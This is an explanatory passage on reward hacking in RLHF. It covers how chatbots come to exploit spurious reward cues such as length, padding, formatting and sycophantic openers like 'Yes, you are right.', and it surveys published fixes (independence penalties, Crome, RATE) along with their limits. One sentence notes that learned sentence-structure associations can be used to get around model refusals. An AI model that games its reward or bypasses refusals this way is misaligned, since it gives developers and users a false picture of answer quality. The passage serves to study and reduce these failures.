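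The chatbot's training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original chatbot, a measure of how far its answers have moved. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales. When β is small, this can turn a moderate correlation in the ratings into a feature of nearly every answer. For example, if the original chatbot is equally likely to give a short answer or the same answer padded with repetition, and padding earns 1.05 more reward, the padded version's share rises from 50% to 89% when β is 0.5, and to more than 99.99% when β is 0.1.

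### A graph for preference data

Raters judge answers that already exist, so the text causes the label, as in CivilComments. The main arrows are:

- Quality → judgement, which developers want the reward model to learn.
- Quality → length, because a complete explanation takes more words. Length then predicts preference even if raters don't care about it.
- Length → judgement and format → judgement, if long answers or tidy bullet points impress raters.
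- Prompt → quality, length and format. A hard question tends to get longer answers, but both answers in a pair share the prompt, so comparing them removes much of this influence.

Published causal graphs differ on whether length affects the judgement directly. *Beyond Reward Hacking* includes an arrow from the spurious factor to the rater's label. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) assume that the true reward depends only on the prompt and "causal attributes" such as factuality and relevance.

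If the graph has a direct arrow from length to the label, length causes the label. The association is spurious only because the developer doesn't want the chatbot to exploit it, and it will persist in new ratings from the same raters. A reward model that has learned their bias will therefore predict held-out ratings better than one that hasn't.

### Independence penalties on rewards

*Beyond Reward Hacking*, from Meta and the University of Chicago, adds the MMD penalties of Veitch and colleagues to the Bradley–Terry loss. The conditional penalty treats "chosen" and "rejected" as the two labels. The graph above supports the marginal (unconditional) penalty, because the judgement is a collider between quality and length.

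In the first experiment, each prompt asked a question and included the user's own tentative answer. The planted cue was the phrase "Yes, you are right.", which opened the chosen reply in 80% of pairs and the rejected reply in the other 20%. The team then trained Llama-3 8B with each reward model and sampled 50 replies per test prompt. All 50 replies contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with the standard reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional penalty.

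The conditional penalty probably did better because the team added the phrase to replies that already had labels, so in this dataset the label caused the cue. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because even if every reply had a 97% chance of containing the phrase, all 50 would contain it for only about one prompt in five. The user's tentative answer was always correct, so the test measured use of the phrase rather than agreement with false claims.

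In a second experiment, the chatbot classified reviews as positive or negative. The team altered the training data so that every positive review was linked to one concept, such as food. The table shows results averaged over three concepts per dataset. Bias measures how far mentioning the concept shifts predictions towards either label, and zero is best.

| Dataset | Measure | Standard | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
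|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Accuracy with concept | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| | Bias | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | Accuracy with concept | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| | Bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | Accuracy with concept | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |
| | Bias | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty gave the lowest bias on all three datasets, but it lowered accuracy on IMDB by 16 points, and even a classifier that guessed at random would have no bias. The baseline is also weak. A BERT classifier that Ravuru and Srivastava trained on film reviews was 91% accurate on Yelp, so some of the gain on Yelp may come from steadier training.

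The unconditional penalty did better on real preference data that mentioned demographic groups, where raters had judged finished answers. The test measured how much gender, race and age affected the model's decisions, such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant. As the graph predicts, the average score fell from 0.121 with the standard reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one.

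For length, both penalties gave better win rates than a standard reward model with a simple length penalty. But when answers are sorted into length bins, the penalty can miss a preference for longer answers within a bin. Suppose easy questions get answers of 100 and 200 words, hard ones get answers of 300 and 400, and the longer answer in each pair earns 1 and the shorter one 0. With two bins divided at 250 words, both bins contain the same rewards, so the penalty is zero even though the longer answer wins every comparison. Narrower bins would detect the preference in this case.

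### Answers edited along causal attributes

A penalty requires someone to name the spurious attribute. Srivastava and colleagues instead name the attributes that should matter. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that determine the quality of an answer.
2. It rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, and the better version becomes the preferred one.
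3. Pairs of answers, both original and edited, are matched with an unrelated question and labelled as ties.
4. A standard reward model scores the new pairs, and only those that it gets wrong or is unsure about are kept.
5. The final reward model trains on the original and new pairs together.

If Δ is the difference in reward between two answers, the loss is

Σ over ranked pairs of −log σ(Δ) + λ · Σ over ties of −½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

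The term for a tie is 0.69 when the rewards are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The published formula has a minus sign before λ, which would encourage differences.)

The ties deal with cues that nobody has listed. For a question about tax, a long answer about photosynthesis is no better than a short one, so a model that prefers the long one incurs a loss. However, the model could learn to ignore length when both answers are off topic and still rely on it otherwise, and the loss does not prevent this.

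The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons unrelated to the prompt. A pairwise model reads both answers together.

| Base model | Type | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | Pairwise | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Bradley–Terry | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Pairwise | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
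| Qwen2.5 7B | Bradley–Terry | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Pairwise | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Bradley–Terry | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Crome's lead over RRM comes mainly from safety questions, where it ranges from 6 to 12 points. On the hardest chat questions, Crome does worse than RRM in three of the six comparisons.

A more direct way to test whether a reward model relies on spurious cues is to paraphrase the texts or add irrelevant material without changing which answer is better. With the pairwise Gemma-2 9B model, Crome beat the other methods on 21 of 23 such changes. The changes still reduced its RewardBench accuracy by 19.8%, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of the sensitivity remained.

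Some of Crome's benefit may come from knowledge in the model that writes the edits. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the smaller Gemma-3 27B, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal parts of the reward model's internal representation, which makes rewards for mathematical answers depend less on length. The ordinary reward models used for comparison penalised long answers, so a fixed length penalty would have made their bias worse. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) measures how well an answer matches the intent behind its prompt and uses this as an extra training signal. It reports a 3.6% improvement in benchmark accuracy over a standard 9B reward model.

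### Rewriting twice to measure an effect

Before correcting a reward model, a developer needs to know how much an attribute affects its scores. Comparing the average reward of long and short answers doesn't show this, because the long ones may also be better. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the quantity of interest as a treatment effect:

effect of attribute W = average of [R(answer with W) − R(same answer without W)]

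A language model can rewrite an answer to add or remove W, but it tends to change other things too. In one test, W was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect the review's reward. The researchers added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o corrected the typos whenever it rewrote a review, without being asked to.

| Version of one review | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
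|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten again | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated effect of −2.0 for the vowel, but this is the effect of the typos. RATE compares the two rewrites and finds an effect of zero. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimates from raw averages and from single rewrites moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

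The RATE paper also tested a sentiment classifier on reviews chosen so that the positive ones were longer. Raw averages showed a large apparent effect of length, while RATE estimated almost none. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

RATE provably gives the correct estimate on average under two assumptions. Unintended changes must be equally likely in both directions of rewriting, and their influence on the reward must not depend on W or on the rest of the answer. Length may violate the first assumption. Shortening an answer removes details, and lengthening it again may add invented ones, so the two versions can differ in accuracy as well as length.

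For several leading reward models, raw averages gave much larger effects of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias comes from correlations in the evaluation data. One model, built partly to reduce length bias, improved less by RATE's estimate than the raw averages implied, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

### When one bias replaces another

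A correction can fix the attribute it targets but make the chatbot worse in other ways. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2 3B using a reward model with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The penalty shortened answers, but it also made the chatbot express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

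The formula for the best chatbot shows how this can happen. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed among the original answers, each with variance 1, and have covariance −0.3 because short answers leave out phrases such as "it is possible that". If λ is the penalty per unit of length, average length falls by λ/β and average confidence rises by 0.3 · λ/β. With λ/β = 2, answers become on average two standard deviations shorter and 0.6 standard deviations more confident, even if the reward model ignores confidence.

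Evaluating the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't reveal this, because the change appears only in what the chatbot writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a chatbot or select answers, then checking length, confidence and sycophancy together.

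Srivastava and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and the standard model's in 22%, with the rest tied. But GPT-4 is also a language model acting as a classifier, and may respond to some of the same cues as the reward models.

### Patterns in RewardBench2

UNMASK, the method that expresses shortcuts as lines of code, can also search for them in preference data. Ravuru and Srivastava ran its discovery and statistical steps on RewardBench2, a benchmark with six subsets. They did not test a reward model, so the results show only which cues are available in the data.

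The table gives some of the patterns. The last column follows from the odds ratios and percentages they report.

| Subset | Pattern in the answer | Outcome | With the pattern | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 82% | 42% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 81% | 41% |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 84% | 72% |
| Safety | An apology, such as "sorry" | Chosen | 89% | 24% |
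| Mathematics | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 86% | 21% |
| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 47% | 24% |

The comparison with answers that lack the pattern is necessary because rejected answers outnumber chosen ones in several subsets. In the Ties subset, the 84% figure alone would overstate the association, because most shorter answers are rejected too. In the sixth subset, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant.

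Length and lists are associated with rejection here, whereas the usual concern is that reward models favour long answers. A reward model that merely penalised length would do well on the Focus subset, so a higher score there wouldn't prove that a correction had removed length bias. The refusal patterns are harder to call spurious, because refusing is often the right answer when a prompt asks for someone's personal information. In the validation data, every answer to such a prompt that contained a refusal phrase was the chosen one.

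### Fine-tuned and prompted language models

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models rely less on such cues. They added seven kinds of cue to reviews and short emotional texts, ranging from simple ones, such as the word "honestly" or a sentence naming the country where the reviewer wrote, to subtler ones, such as formal language or the style of Shakespeare. In the training data, each cue became more common as the rating rose or the emotion grew stronger. One test set kept this pattern and another reversed it.

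The table shows macro F1, which gives each label equal weight, averaged over the 12 combinations of dataset and cue. The last three rows show methods designed for robustness, namely AFR, A2R and causal rationalisation. A2R and causal rationalisation are meant to base their predictions only on the relevant parts of a text.

| Model | Cue as in training | Cue reversed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73 | 40 | 33 |
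| Llama-2 7B | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Llama-2 13B | 64 | 47 | 16 |
| Llama-3 8B | 67 | 52 | 15 |
| A2R | 53 | 36 | 18 |
| Causal rationalisation | 56 | 37 | 20 |
| AFR | 72 | 40 | 32 |

The fine-tuned Llama models did better than BERT when the cue reversed, but they still lost 11 to 16 points, and the largest of them lost the most. Causal rationalisation had a smaller drop than BERT only because it started lower. With the cue reversed, it scored 3 points below BERT.

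Fine-tuning can still teach newer language models a shortcut. In 2026 experiments by Matton and colleagues, language models fine-tuned on data with a strong shortcut ranked texts worse than chance when the correlation reversed. Balanced training data largely prevented this, so the failure came from the fine-tuning data rather than a lack of ability.

A prompted model isn't fitted to the user's labelled data, so it can't learn that dataset's spurious correlations except from examples in the prompt. It can, however, bring associations from its earlier training. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models had learned to associate certain sentence structures with certain subjects, and that this reliance could be used to get around their refusals. Its results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 are tentative because the researchers couldn't confirm that the suspected dataset was used to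 train those models. They didn't test reasoning models, so the results don't show whether reasoning before answering reduces the reliance.

### What each remedy needs access to

Many companies use language models that they can reach only through another company's service. They can't add a training penalty or edit the model's vectors, which rules out most of the causal methods.

| Remedy | Access to the model | Other requirements |
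|---|---|---|
| Independence penalty | Training the weights | Training data with the attribute recorded |
| Edited answers and ties (Crome) | Training the weights | Preference data and a model that writes the edits |
| Retraining the last layer | Internal vectors | Labelled examples, ideally balanced by group |
| Concept erasure (LEACE) | Internal vectors, with the ability to change them | Examples with the attribute recorded |
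| Averaging over edited inputs (Matton and colleagues) | Output probabilities | A known attribute and a model that can edit it |
| Measuring an effect by rewriting twice (RATE) | Output scores | A model that can rewrite in both directions |

RATE only diagnoses a problem, so averaging over edited inputs is the main remedy in the table that works without access to the model's internals. Applying it to a reward model's length bias would require versions of each answer that differ in length but are equally good.

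A developer who trains several reward models can also combine their scores without changing any of them. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) notes that chatbots trained with such ensembles can be more robust but can still exploit errors in the reward. If the reward models all learned from the same raters, they may share a preference for long answers, and averaging their scores would not remove it.
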